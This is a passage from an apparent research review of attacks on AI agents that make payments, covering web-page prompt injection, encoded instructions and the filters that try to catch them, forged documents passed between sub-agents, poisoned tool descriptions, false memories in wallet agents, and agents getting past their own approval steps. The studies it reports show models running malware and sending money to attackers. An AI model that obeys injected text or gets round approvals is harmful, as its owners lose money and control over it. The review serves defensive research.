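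Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's findings with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint thought that the same templates on several domains pointed to organised tooling. That inference is uncertain. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their injections, many of which were defensive, so website owners with no criminal purpose also reuse each other's wording.

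Both searches would probably have missed the message that Grok received, because Common Crawl leaves out most social media and a search for known phrases will not recognise an instruction in Morse code. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss obfuscated text and text in languages other than English. They also note that a website can show an injection only to particular agents and send the archive's crawler a harmless page. The scans therefore give a minimum count of plainly worded injections, but they cannot be used to estimate how common encoding tricks are.

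### Pages that ask agents for money

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported two campaigns that hid instructions to AI systems on websites. Only one tried to make agents pay, according to Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

That campaign used a fake documentation page for a Python software library. Its creator filled the page with search terms so that an agent seeking coding help would find it. Text placed off-screen and metadata for search engines presented buying a $3 licence as the way to fix an error. The page offered a card payment or a transfer of about 0.0012 ether to a fixed address, and supplied a fake access key in return. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the fraud did not depend on agents alone. Zscaler linked the page to ten code repositories that led to similar websites.

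The other campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text told models to treat the fake website as the official one and rank it first. This could send people or agents to a fraudulent page, but the page contained no request for payment.

The text was hidden only from human visitors. A program reading the page received it as ordinary words, so it was not an encoding trick. The first campaign has more in common with transitive trust, because the agent's own search leads it to the page and it may then treat the seller's claim as technical advice.

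Zscaler tested the payment page on its own agent, which had a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit. The test used no real money. Four of the 26 models made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four are older than their makers' current models. Zscaler's sandboxed tests measured susceptibility. The only real-world evidence is that somebody published the pages, although Zscaler called its test results "measurable real-world impact".

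The attacker's Ethereum address had received payments, but for larger amounts than the page requested. Zscaler suggests that these payments came from earlier attacks. Some agents may still have paid by card, since card payments would not appear on a blockchain. The available evidence shows an attempted theft with no confirmed victim among agents.

The low price could help such a payment pass an authorisation check. A limit of $500 per transaction, like Bankr's, would allow a $3 payment, but an allowlist of recipients would reject it.

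### Agents using customers' bank logins

In October 2026 the same question of who had requested an action arose at ordinary banks. Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, an Axios report based largely on unnamed sources, that major US banks were finding third-party AI agents inside customer accounts. Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among the banks dealing with these risks. Customers had generally given the agents their login details, but the access was "unauthorized" in the sense that most banks require people to log in themselves.

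When someone logs in, a bank checks a password and perhaps a one-time code or a familiar device. These checks show that the visitor has what the customer is supposed to have. An agent using the same credentials in the customer's browser can also pass them, and the bank then records the session as the customer's. The bank has no separate identity for the agent and no record of what the customer asked it to do.

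A bank may notice signs of automation, such as unusually fast or regular clicks, but those suggest only that a program is present. One executive told Mills that banks struggle to tell agents apart, or to know whether an agent was authorised by the customer or gained access in some other way. Even an authorised agent might be following an instruction from a web page it has just read, and the resulting transfer would look to the bank like one the customer wanted.

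The alternative is delegated access, in which the customer approves a named service and the bank gives that service its own credential. The bank can then identify the service, restrict it to certain actions and cancel its access without changing the customer's password. Mills reports that most banks have authorised read-only access or are moving towards it, and that they already grant it to budgeting applications such as Quicken. An agent with read-only access cannot move money through that connection. If banks later let agents make payments with their own credentials, they will know which agent sent an order but will still need to check separately that the customer wanted it.

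Sharing a password with an agent also lets the agent do everything the customer can do online. This resembles permission elevation, although the customer does it voluntarily and it doesn't require an attacker. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking third-party agents, according to Mills's sources, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them.

There is no public evidence that these agents have stolen anything. Mills's sources described some that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions, but mentioned no losses. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Depending on what the bank means by "rogue", customers' own agents could still have been logging in. *Major U.S. banks detect unauthorized third-party AI agents inside customer accounts* (2026), an entry on the security-incident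 website pwn.watch, noted on 23 October that nobody had reported account takeovers or fraud losses. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* covered the story the same day, but it relied on the Axios report and an interview with Mills, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Which losses become public

Most known cases involve cryptocurrency, partly because outsiders can see the transfers and partly because agents that post on X have an audience watching for mistakes. Only the customer and the banks involved can see the record of a theft through a bank login, and banks rarely publish individual thefts. If the bank records the agent's session as the customer's, it may not know that an agent was involved. The lack of reported bank thefts involving agents is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred.

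Security companies choose which attacks to publicise, and they have an interest in drawing attention to threats their products address. Zscaler's report, for example, ends with the name under which its own platform detects the pages. Other researchers can check the web domains, repositories and payment address that Zscaler published, but nobody outside the company can tell how many harmless or failed campaigns it left out.

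Incident trackers can introduce errors. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Zscaler's findings, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, which Zscaler had not shown. Another AI-generated entry, OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), classifies the contest payout as an unauthorised transfer and a harm to property. A count of thefts based on such entries would wrongly include an attempt and a prize.

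Small thefts are probably missing as well, since a company may never notice a $3 charge for a software licence among an agent's other purchases. There is also no public count of the payments agents make, so even a complete list of thefts would not give the risk per payment.

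## Experiments with encoded instructions

The web searches described above looked for known phrases, so they would have missed an instruction in Morse code. Laboratory tests avoid that problem because the researchers write the encoded messages themselves. These tests have measured how well models read disguised text and how well filters detect it, but few have involved payments.

### How an encoded message passes a filter

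A filter that rejects any message containing the word "hello" will let through "Khoor", which is the same word with each letter moved three places along the alphabet. If the sender has asked a language model to decode the message, the model answers "Hello", and any program that reads the model's output receives the word in plain English.

An encoded instruction to an agent can do harm in two ways. The model may decode it, treat it as an order and call a tool. Or the model may only translate it, as asked, and another program may treat the translation as an order, which is apparently how Grok's Morse code reply led to a payment in May 2026. Training the model to ignore injected orders may not help in the second case, because the model never has to follow the instruction.

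Models can decode encoded text partly because legitimate work requires it. *AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of web service replies, which often arrive in an encoding called Base64. A developer could make a filter decode everything before inspecting it, but this works only if the filter tries the right encoding. Blocking all encoded text would also block legitimate work.

The table shows the main families, using the same greeting.

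| Family | How it works | "Hello" in this form |
|---|---|---|
| Standard encodings | A public table turns text into other symbols, as in Base64 or binary | SGVsbG8= |
| Classical ciphers | A simple rule replaces or reorders letters; Morse code belongs here too | Khoor |
| Altered or invisible characters | Look-alike symbols replace letters, or characters with no visible shape carry the text | H3ll0 |
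| Other languages | The filter learned mostly from English | Bonjour |
| Fragments | Each piece looks harmless and the model joins them | "Hel" in one message, "lo" in the next |

### Mismatched generalisation

In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed an explanation they called mismatched generalisation. A model first learns from a large body of text that includes ciphers, computer code and many languages. Later safety training covers fewer forms of text, so the model can read requests in forms that its training to refuse did not cover. According to the summary of this idea in *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), models may become more vulnerable as requests move further from the text used in safety training.

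Filters trained on labelled examples of attacks have a similar weakness. Giarrusso and colleagues report that suitable examples are scarce or unavailable in most languages. To help fill the gap, they had 48 students attack a small Italian model and collected 1,364 conversations.

The 2023 explanation concerned jailbreaks and applies less directly to payments, because a model may not be trained to refuse them. For payments, it matters more whether developers have trained the model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. According to Damianakis and Psounis, training against attacks includes few encoded or reworded examples, so a similar mismatch is likely.

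### What newer models can read

More capable models decode more ciphers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length.

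Zhu and colleagues also read transcripts from three of the models. Successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.793), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The accuracy figures use the best of ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak, so they reflect what a persistent attacker could obtain rather than the result of a typical first attempt.

A filter may still block a cipher that the model can read. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology prompts, Anthropic's classifier blocked most of the jailbreaks nearly every time, though a few usually got through. Decoding also uses some of the model's capacity. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of an Opus 4.6 variant without safety refusals by 40% on average. A payment order needs less reasoning than most agentic tasks, but it may contain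 a long address that the model must reproduce exactly.

Tools can help a model decode text that it cannot decode unaided. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid instructions in characters that people cannot see. For each of 30 trivia questions, the invisible text told the model to reply with a word other than the correct answer. Graves tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 answers.

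Without the tool, the models gave the hidden answer in 0.1% to 16.9% of trials, depending on the model. With it, the range rose to 1.6% to 71.2%, because a model could write a short program to decode the characters. However, most trials included hints in the system prompt about the presence of hidden text or how to decode it. With no hints, the models gave the hidden answer in at most 1.1% of trials without the tool and at most 11% with it.

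The results without hints are more relevant to attacks through a web page, because the attacker usually cannot add hints to the agent's system prompt. An attacker who talks to the agent directly has an advantage, because they can hint that there is something to decode just by asking the model to translate a message.

Graves also tested hidden text that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% for Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, which suggests that these models still resist some injections after decoding them. Compliance rose from 43.7% to 59.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, but that rise is hard to interpret because all of the adversarial trials included full decoding instructions, while some of the harmless trials gave only partial hints or none.

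### How often attackers use obfuscation

In October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis released *PIAtlas* with what they believe is the largest freely licensed collection of public prompt-injection datasets. They surveyed public datasets from January 2022 to May 2026 and kept the 20 that had a suitable licence and some form of labelling. These held 868,374 records. Removing exact duplicates left 444,498 distinct attack instructions. Some private collections are far larger. For example, the company Lakera has logged over 40 million submissions to its game Gandalf.

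About 94% of the collection came from public contests and games, and some entries are not attacks, so it does not show what criminals do. For closer study, Damianakis and Psounis chose 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and a random sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people emailed a simulated assistant to try to make it send a message. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each template, and the first author checked 300 of them without seeing the model's labels.

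The labels divide attacks into six classes according to how the attacker builds the text. One attack can belong to several classes.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | Contest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier ones | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, for example with a fake system label | 35.3% | 75.6% |
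| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | 5.4% | 68.7% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply, such as urgency or authority | 29.5% | 66.6% |
| Scenario framing | The situation, such as a game or a fictional role | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| Output coercion | The form of the answer, for example by forbidding a refusal | 8.4% | 11.8% |

Obfuscation was far more common in the contest, where people could adjust their messages to a live defence. Its share there was 68.7%, or 63.2% after correcting for labelling errors, which hardly changes the contrast. But the category covers much more than encoding tricks, including rewording, instructions written as computer code and instructions buried in filler, so the share of contest entries that used a cipher must be lower, possibly by a lot. The sample also over-represents submissions that got the assistant to send an email.

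Attackers rarely relied on obfuscation alone. Of the 252 benchmark templates that used it, only 4 belonged to no other class. This makes sense, because disguising a text gives a model no reason to obey it.

Success was rare in the two contests for which Damianakis and Psounis had results. In LLMail-Inject, 2,027 of 148,514 distinct submissions (1.4%) succeeded. In the SaTML contest, where players tried to extract a secret from a model, 2,354 of 47,682 did (4.9%). The combined rate is 2.2%. It counts each distinct text once, however often people sent it, so it isn't the success rate per attempt. It also combines all classes of submission, so it can't be used to compare obfuscated submissions with plain ones.

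Outside contests, obfuscation seems less common. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 publicly disclosed attacks on AI products from 2024 to 2026, none of which involved stealing money. One used obfuscation, and another had a documented variant that did. Many of the attacks were demonstrations by security researchers on products whose defences could be bypassed with plain text.

Two agent benchmarks, Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent, contain no obfuscated templates, so a defence that scores well on either could still fail against encoded text.

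### Filters that look for encoded text

A filter that checks only the surface of a prompt does poorly against obfuscated prompts. Wang ran 250 attack prompts, 25 in each of ten categories, through simulated filters for an email assistant. Nineteen of the 25 obfuscated prompts passed the strictest filter, more than in any other category. Wang counted an attack as successful if the filter let the prompt through, whether or not a model would have obeyed it.

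Wang also gives a rate of 97.6% for obfuscation combined with emotional pressure, but calculated it without testing such prompts, so it is not evidence about combined attacks. The formula is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B) + ε, where P(A) and P(B) are the rates at which each kind of prompt passes alone and ε is an assumed bonus of 0.04 to 0.14. Without the bonus, the result is about 87%. Even this lower figure assumes that a combined prompt passes whenever either part would pass alone, but a real filter could reject the whole message because of one suspicious part.

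A guard that decodes text before checking it can catch the encodings its designer had in mind. *The Framing Gap* (2026) describes a guard meant to stop an agent running GPT-4o from sending out a secret. Attackers asked the model to write the secret in disguised form. They succeeded in 56.7% of trials with no guard and in 50.0% with a guard that looked for the exact secret. A version that first decoded several common encodings cut the rate to zero for those encodings, but 33.3% of attacks succeeded when they used encodings it had not been built to handle.

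*ClawGuard* (2026), a security system for agents that use tools, instead checks the commands an agent is about to run for signs of encoding. It holds heavily disguised commands until the user approves them. The system does not need to decode a command correctly, but it depends on a list of recognisable signs and on the user reviewing the command carefully.

A more general method measures the average number of characters per token. A tokenizer splits text into fragments before a model reads it, and it has single tokens for strings that were common in the tokenizer's training text. An ordinary English word often needs only one token, while a ciphered word needs several. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives the example of a 613-character passage that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits into 128 tokens, an average of 4.8 characters per token. A ciphered copy takes 294 tokens, which lowers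 the average to 2.1. The paper's filter flags any text whose average is below a threshold, which is 2.92 for this tokenizer.

Zychlinski and Kainan, who work at the software company JFrog, tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised copies of each: Base64, binary, a Caesar cipher, reversed text and letters replaced by digits. The filter classified 99.7% to 99.9% of all the texts correctly with tokenizers from four model families. It requires almost no extra computation, since the model has to tokenize the text anyway.

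The paper reports no separate false-alarm rate, but its other results allow an estimate. For each tokenizer, accuracy was identical on four of the five encodings, which suggests that most errors were ordinary prompts wrongly flagged. That would put false alarms at roughly 0.4% to 1.2% of ordinary prompts. The rate on new text could be higher, because the researchers appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy.

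False alarms could be a much bigger problem for an agent that handles cryptocurrency. Blockchain addresses and transaction identifiers are long strings of random-looking characters, which also split into short tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan check a few tokens at a time to find a disguised passage inside normal text, and a filter used this way would probably flag many legitimate payment requests. A developer could exempt anything formatted like an address, but would then need to check addresses separately.

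The method also covers only some of the families. An instruction in plain French would probably pass the filter because it is normal language, and so would fragments made of ordinary words. Ordinary Chinese and Arabic text can look obfuscated, so the filter needs a second tokenizer to recognise it. Zychlinski and Kainan tested whether the filter could recognise disguised text, but did not run attacks against a model behind it.

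Invisible characters are easier to deal with, because a program can delete them before the model reads the text. But Graves warns that removing every zero-width character would damage some emoji and text in Indian scripts, and recommends targeting the specific patterns used to carry hidden messages.

### Encoding untrusted text as a defence

Developers can also use encoding to protect against attacks. In the Base64 defence, the application encodes all outside content, such as web pages and emails, and leaves the user's request in plain text. The model can still read the encoded text, but the difference in format sets it apart from the request, so the model is less likely to follow instructions in that content.

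Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings*, tested their defense on GPT-4 and GPT-4o against 50 types of attack placed in emails, tables, news articles and programming questions. On GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 12.0% to 1.9% in the email test and from 36.8% to 1.4% in the table test.

GPT-4o's score on multilingual mathematics questions also fell from 53.1 to 5.2, and its translation score fell from 49.6 to 14.1. An agent that misreads numbers this often would be dangerous with money even if nobody attacked it.

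Zhang and colleagues therefore give the model three versions of the outside text: plain, Base64 and a Caesar cipher. For a task with fixed answers, they add up the probabilities the model assigns to each answer across the three versions and choose the answer with the highest total. For free text, they call the model again to combine the three responses. This restored GPT-4o's mathematics score to 52.0 and reduced attack success to 1.5% for emails and 1.0% for tables. The method requires three model calls instead of one, or four for free text.

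These results come from 2024 versions of the models and a fixed list of attacks. An adaptive attacker would know about the three versions and could try to write an instruction that survives the final step. Newer models should lose less accuracy, because Opus 4.6 read ciphers well in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. But if a model reads Base64 as easily as English, the encoding may also separate data from instructions less clearly. That could weaken the protection, and only a new test could show which effect is larger.

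The method is also hard to apply to payments. Averaging works when the model chooses from a short list of answers, but a payment agent has to produce one exact address and amount. If the three versions led to different addresses, the safe response would be to stop rather than let the model combine them.

### From a decoded message to a payment

An encoded message moves money only if it succeeds at every stage from the filter to the authorisation layer. The probability of theft is the product of the message's probabilities of success at each stage, given that it succeeded at all earlier stages.

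Each experiment covers only part of this sequence. Wang measured whether prompts passed a filter. Zhu and colleagues mainly measured how much of its ability a model keeps when it reads disguised questions. Graves measured decoding and obedience together, using harmless answers. None of them tested a model with access to a wallet. Multiplying their results would not give a meaningful estimate for the whole sequence, because the experiments used different models, encodings and filters.

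The evidence indicates that encoding helps an attacker only if something would have stopped the plain version, such as a filter, a trained refusal or a person reading the message. Otherwise, it mostly makes the model more likely to misread the instruction. To measure how much encoding helps with theft, researchers would have to send the same payment request in plain and encoded form to an agent with a test wallet, with and without a filter, and count the signed transfers.

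Encoding also helps an attacker less with payments than with stolen secrets. The secret in *The Framing Gap* could leave the system encoded because the attacker could decode it later. A payment order must contain a valid recipient and amount before the wallet can sign it. The encoding is gone by then, so checks in the authorisation layer work as they would for a request in plain English.

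## Experiments with trusted agents, tools, memory and approvals

A payment order in plain English moves money only if an agent acts on it and the agent's permissions cover the payment. Researchers have tested whether agents act on orders that reach them through other agents, tool descriptions and stored memories. They have studied permissions mainly through approval steps, in which a person or a program must agree before an agent acts. Few of these experiments used a wallet, so most of the results show how an attack works but not how often it would take money.

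### How a request gains standing

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, describe what an agent works from at time t as a context with four parts:

c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)

Here p_t is what users type, d_t is outside data such as web pages, k is fixed knowledge and h_t is the history of earlier interactions. The model receives all four together and assigns a probability to each possible action, and the agent takes the most probable one.

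If a stranger's post reaches the agent as part of d_t and the agent saves its conversations, the post becomes part of h_{t+1}, next to the owner's real instructions. The agent then reads the same words from its own records. Developers can train a model to be wary of web pages, but an agent that distrusted its own history would be of little use.

Something similar happens when one agent reads a web page and then sends a request to a second agent that has a payment tool. The second agent receives the request from another agent and may never see the page. The model trusts tool descriptions highly from the start, because the client loads them before the user asks for anything and the model treats them as guidance on how to do its work.

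Asking for confirmation doesn't help if the question goes back to the same source. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, describe a case from a two-week red-team exercise in which two agents correctly distrusted an email. To check it, they asked the owner's Discord account to confirm its own identity, although an attacker might have controlled that account.

Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and attributed every attack on agents' tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion". A principal is the party for whom a system acts. Chu classified the papers alone, so this attribution is one person's judgement, but it matches the confused deputy pattern already known to security engineers.

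### Orders from a peer agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, examined whether agents would install malware on a test computer. They used 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models. The instruction to install the malware reached the agents in one of three ways.

| Condition | How the order arrived | Models that ran the malware |
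|---|---|---|
| Direct | In the attacker's own message | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Poisoned document | In hidden text that the agent found while answering an innocent question | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Peer agent | From another agent that had read such a document | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Five models carried out the direct order even though their own output had identified it as malicious. A model would have less reason to refuse a payment order than to refuse malware.

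Lupinacci and colleagues used six prompts, ran each up to three times and counted a model as vulnerable if the malware ran even once, so a high percentage does not mean that nearly every attempt worked. The most effective prompts are easier to compare. The best one for the peer condition worked on all 18 models, while the best one for the poisoned document worked on 77.8% of them.

The evidence that models trust other agents more than people or documents comes from just three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused the order when it came from a document, and Llama 4 refused it both from a document and from the attacker. All three carried it out when it came from another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply less strict rules to requests from other agents.

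The second agent may instead have run the command because its job was to execute what it received, and the first agent had passed on the bare command without the urgent, manipulative language that surrounded it in the document. The same model might have run the same bare command for a person. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to send identical text labelled once as a person's request and once as an agent's.

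The peer attack's success also depended on the second agent's tools. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three of the models a tool that could only run a network test. The attack failed because the second agent took the network address from the message and ignored the rest. When the tool had an option for running other programs, the attack worked on all three models. A similarly narrow tool for payments would pay only registered suppliers, though an agent using it could still pay the wrong supplier or the wrong amount.

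### Newer models and weaker sub-agents

Leading models from 2026 are better at resisting plain orders from other agents. None of the five current models in the simulation of the Grok theft repeated the mistake. Wang and Mannby (2026) found in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* that an explicit instruction addressed to agents failed in every system where they tried it. Forged documents that gave no instructions worked better.

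Wang and Mannby tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In both, a main agent, or orchestrator, can hand part of a task to a sub-agent, often a cheaper model. They wrote 180 fictional facts, each with a two-option question, and stored them as records. They then added forged documents that supported the wrong answer and left the genuine records in place. Each forgery had two visible faults: it predated the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a line that every genuine record had.

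The table shows how many of the 180 questions each arrangement answered wrongly. Claude Code used Opus 5 as orchestrator and Haiku 4.5 as the weaker model, while Codex used GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker model reads them alone | Orchestrator relies on the weaker model | Orchestrator relies on an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
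| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegating to an equally strong model did no harm, so the main problem was the weaker reader, Haiku 4.5. In the test with five forged documents, its report mentioned the missing line in only 96 of 180 cases. The orchestrator, Opus 5, gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 cases where the report didn't mention it. Opus 5 also contributed to the errors by failing to act on the warning in 21 of the 96 cases where the report did.

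Opus 5 also checked less when it delegated, averaging 3.2 steps with tools instead of 6.3. Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation removes the occasion to check, but they call this a hypothesis because their experiment did not vary the checking separately. The attack did not work in a code repository, where an agent can verify a claim with one search.

Strong orchestrators were sometimes fooled even when they read the files themselves. Without delegating, Codex gave the wrong answer to 172 of the 180 questions when the forgery was a notice correcting the record. Claude Code gave the wrong answer to 175 when the researchers removed both faults from the notice. Delegation makes a difference when a careful reader would catch the forgery and a careless one would not. The researchers decided when the orchestrators delegated, so the rates with delegation don't apply to tasks that an orchestrator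 would have handled itself.

The orchestrator's final answer in these tests was a name, but it could also be a supplier's account number. If a cheap sub-agent takes that number from a forged invoice, the orchestrator may pass it to the payment tool as fact. The invoice contains no injected instructions, so a defence that looks for them would miss the forgery. The orchestrator could instead read the original invoice itself, or the payment system could compare the account number with the one the supplier registered earlier.

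Identity labels can also affect which sub-agent an orchestrator relies on. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 1,890 tasks on 16 combinations of model and agent software. Each orchestrator had four sub-agents, one of which ignored risks, followed an attack or sought control. Swapping the model-family labels that sub-agents displayed, without changing the underlying models, nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response.

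When another sub-agent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 systems. That figure covers only these conflicts, not all tasks, and the conflicts appear to have been uncommon, since the researchers recorded the risky sub-agent keeping its authority after a contradiction in only 760 of 27,826 valid runs. When the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

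Of the three defences Mao, Qian and colleagues tried while the agents were running, hiding the identity labels helped most consistently. Checking before acting helped only when the agent software gave the orchestrator enough of the sub-agents' evidence. The tasks involved files and software, not payments, but an attacker could presumably fake the label of a trusted payment assistant in the same way.

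### Poisoned tool descriptions

An agent connected to several tool servers reads all of their tool descriptions together, so a malicious server can affect how the agent uses a legitimate server's tools. For example, the description of a currency converter could include a false rule that all transfers go through a certain address. Even if the agent never uses the converter, it could put that address in the recipient field of a genuine payment tool.

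In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested poisoned tool descriptions alongside 353 genuine tools from 45 public servers. They wrote 1,348 cases, each pairing an ordinary user request with a poisoned description. Some descriptions contained instructions to make an extra call to a genuine tool, for instance to read a secret file. Others contained instructions to change an input, such as the recipient of an email. They counted an attack as successful if the agent used a genuine tool to follow those instructions.

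Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. No model explicitly refused more than 3% of the time, but attacks could also fail without a refusal. Many failed attacks had no visible effect on the agent, and in others the agent called the poisoned tool itself, which also counted as a failed attack. All of the models are now old, so the results are a baseline and not an estimate for current agents.

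The wording of a tool description strongly affected whether an attack worked. Wang, Gao and colleagues copied attacks from benchmarks built around poisoned tool results, and almost none worked as tool descriptions. Those attacks stated a harmful action but not when to perform it. A developer who tests an agent only with malicious web pages and emails could therefore miss its weakness to malicious tool descriptions.

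The agents in *MCPTox* ran with a standard system prompt, so the benchmark mainly tested the models' own resistance. Developers can also scan servers for malicious content before connecting to them. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) built malicious servers for 12 categories of attack and found that existing scanners did not protect well enough against these attacks.

Even a good scan may go out of date. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol has no way to fix the version of a tool description. An operator can therefore offer a harmless description, wait for users to trust it and then replace it. A client could guard against this by storing a fingerprint of the approved description and asking the user to approve it again if it changes.

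A payment server can also have its own defenses. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) compares ordinary servers with hardened ones that keep policy out of their descriptions, use allowlists, check sensitive inputs themselves and log the inputs of each call. In the currency converter example, an allowlist on the payment server would reject the false address, no matter why the agent used it.

Agents also install "skills", which are packages of instructions and code for particular tasks. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) examined 1,566 paths through which a skill's content might reach a sensitive operation in 11 agents. Attacker-controlled content was shown to reach the operation on about 103 of them (6.6%), and it caused harm every time. The agents ran in permissive settings and did not ask for approval. Approval reduced the danger only where the rules covered the operation and the software checked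 it.

### False memories in wallet agents

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Patlan and colleagues report that agents built with it managed more than $25 million. The framework's payment plugin keeps private keys away from the model, but the model can still use the plugin to make a transfer.

The researchers first asked for money in a reply on X. The agent sent 0.001 ether on a test network and then the same amount on the main Ethereum network, where ether has real value. Next, the researchers put outside text between markers and told the model to treat it as data, which stopped the simple attack.

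The markers did not protect the agent's memory. ElizaOS stored conversations from every user and platform in a shared database and gave them to the model as context. The researchers sent the agent a Discord message containing a harmless question and a false record of earlier exchanges. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. When a different user later made a normal transfer request on X, the agent sent test ether to the attacker's address, even though the attacker was no longer present.

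Patlan and colleagues then built a benchmark, CrAIBench, and used it to test GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 135 multi-step tasks with 564 injections. The tasks covered transfers, trading, NFTs and votes in online organisations. Each injection appeared either in a tool result or in what looked like retrieved memory. The success rate of attacks through tool results fell to nearly zero on Sonnet 3.7, but attacks through memory still succeeded 55.1% of the time on the most advanced reasoning model tested.

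The comparison may exaggerate the difference between the two routes. The researchers wrapped the tool-result injections in a conspicuous message that had worked well in earlier tests, but introduced the memories with a neutral phrase. Newer models may have learned to recognise that message. Still, the ElizaOS experiment shows that false memories have a practical advantage, because they remain after the attacker leaves.

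The first of the two kinds of defence tested was a system prompt that warned the model about harmful instructions or told it to ask the user before any financial transaction. These prompts greatly reduced the success of attacks through tool results but were much less effective against false memories. A false memory can contain what looks like an earlier approval, so the model may not ask again.

The second defence was fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Patlan and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on 2,199 blockchain requests extended with false memories and 3,000 ordinary tasks. Of 121 attacks against single-step tasks, 103 (85.1%) succeeded before fine-tuning and 2 (1.7%) afterwards. The share of tasks the model completed correctly under attack rose from 44.6% to 85.1%.

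That is a large improvement. However, the training and test attacks were of the same general kind, and the single-step tasks were simpler than the multi-step ones in the main benchmark. An adaptive attacker could look for false memories unlike those in the training set. Fine-tuning also doesn't change the database, so another model using the same memory would still be exposed.

Experiments with newer models suggest that attackers now have more trouble planting a false memory. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied the files in which Claude Code and Codex keep instructions and preferences between sessions. Untrusted outside text rarely caused the agents to overwrite these files, but a malicious instruction already in them could affect the current session and later ones. The results varied substantially with the model and the attacker's goal.

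The researchers tested Opus 4.7, Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. They did not study how the malicious text got into the files, but mention that people often copy agent configurations from public repositories. Doing so gives a stranger's instructions the same standing as the user's own. For a wallet agent, a safer design would record who wrote each memory and check any payment address taken from memory against a list the agent cannot edit.

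### How an agent's permissions grow

An attacker who can influence an agent still needs the agent to have permission to make the payment. The attacker can grant that permission by sending the agent's wallet an asset that carries it, such as the membership NFT that Grok's wallet reportedly received. This step involves no model error, so testing the model will not reveal the problem. A developer can find it by sending the asset to a test wallet and checking whether the wallet's limits change.

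A spending limit has a different weakness if the agent can help to change it. The agent might have access to the settings page, the credential that authorises a change or the channel its owner uses to confirm one. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents with access to their own approval channel could get past the approval step, though results varied widely by model. The wallet provider responded by adding a warning to its documentation.

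Even a genuine approval can permit more than the owner intended. If the owner approves a coffee purchase for 25 USDC and the software lets the agent use that approval twice, the owner pays 50 USDC. If the owner has ticked "allow similar", a loosely written rule might extend the approval to another merchant. If the amount changes after the owner approves it, the payment no longer matches the approval.

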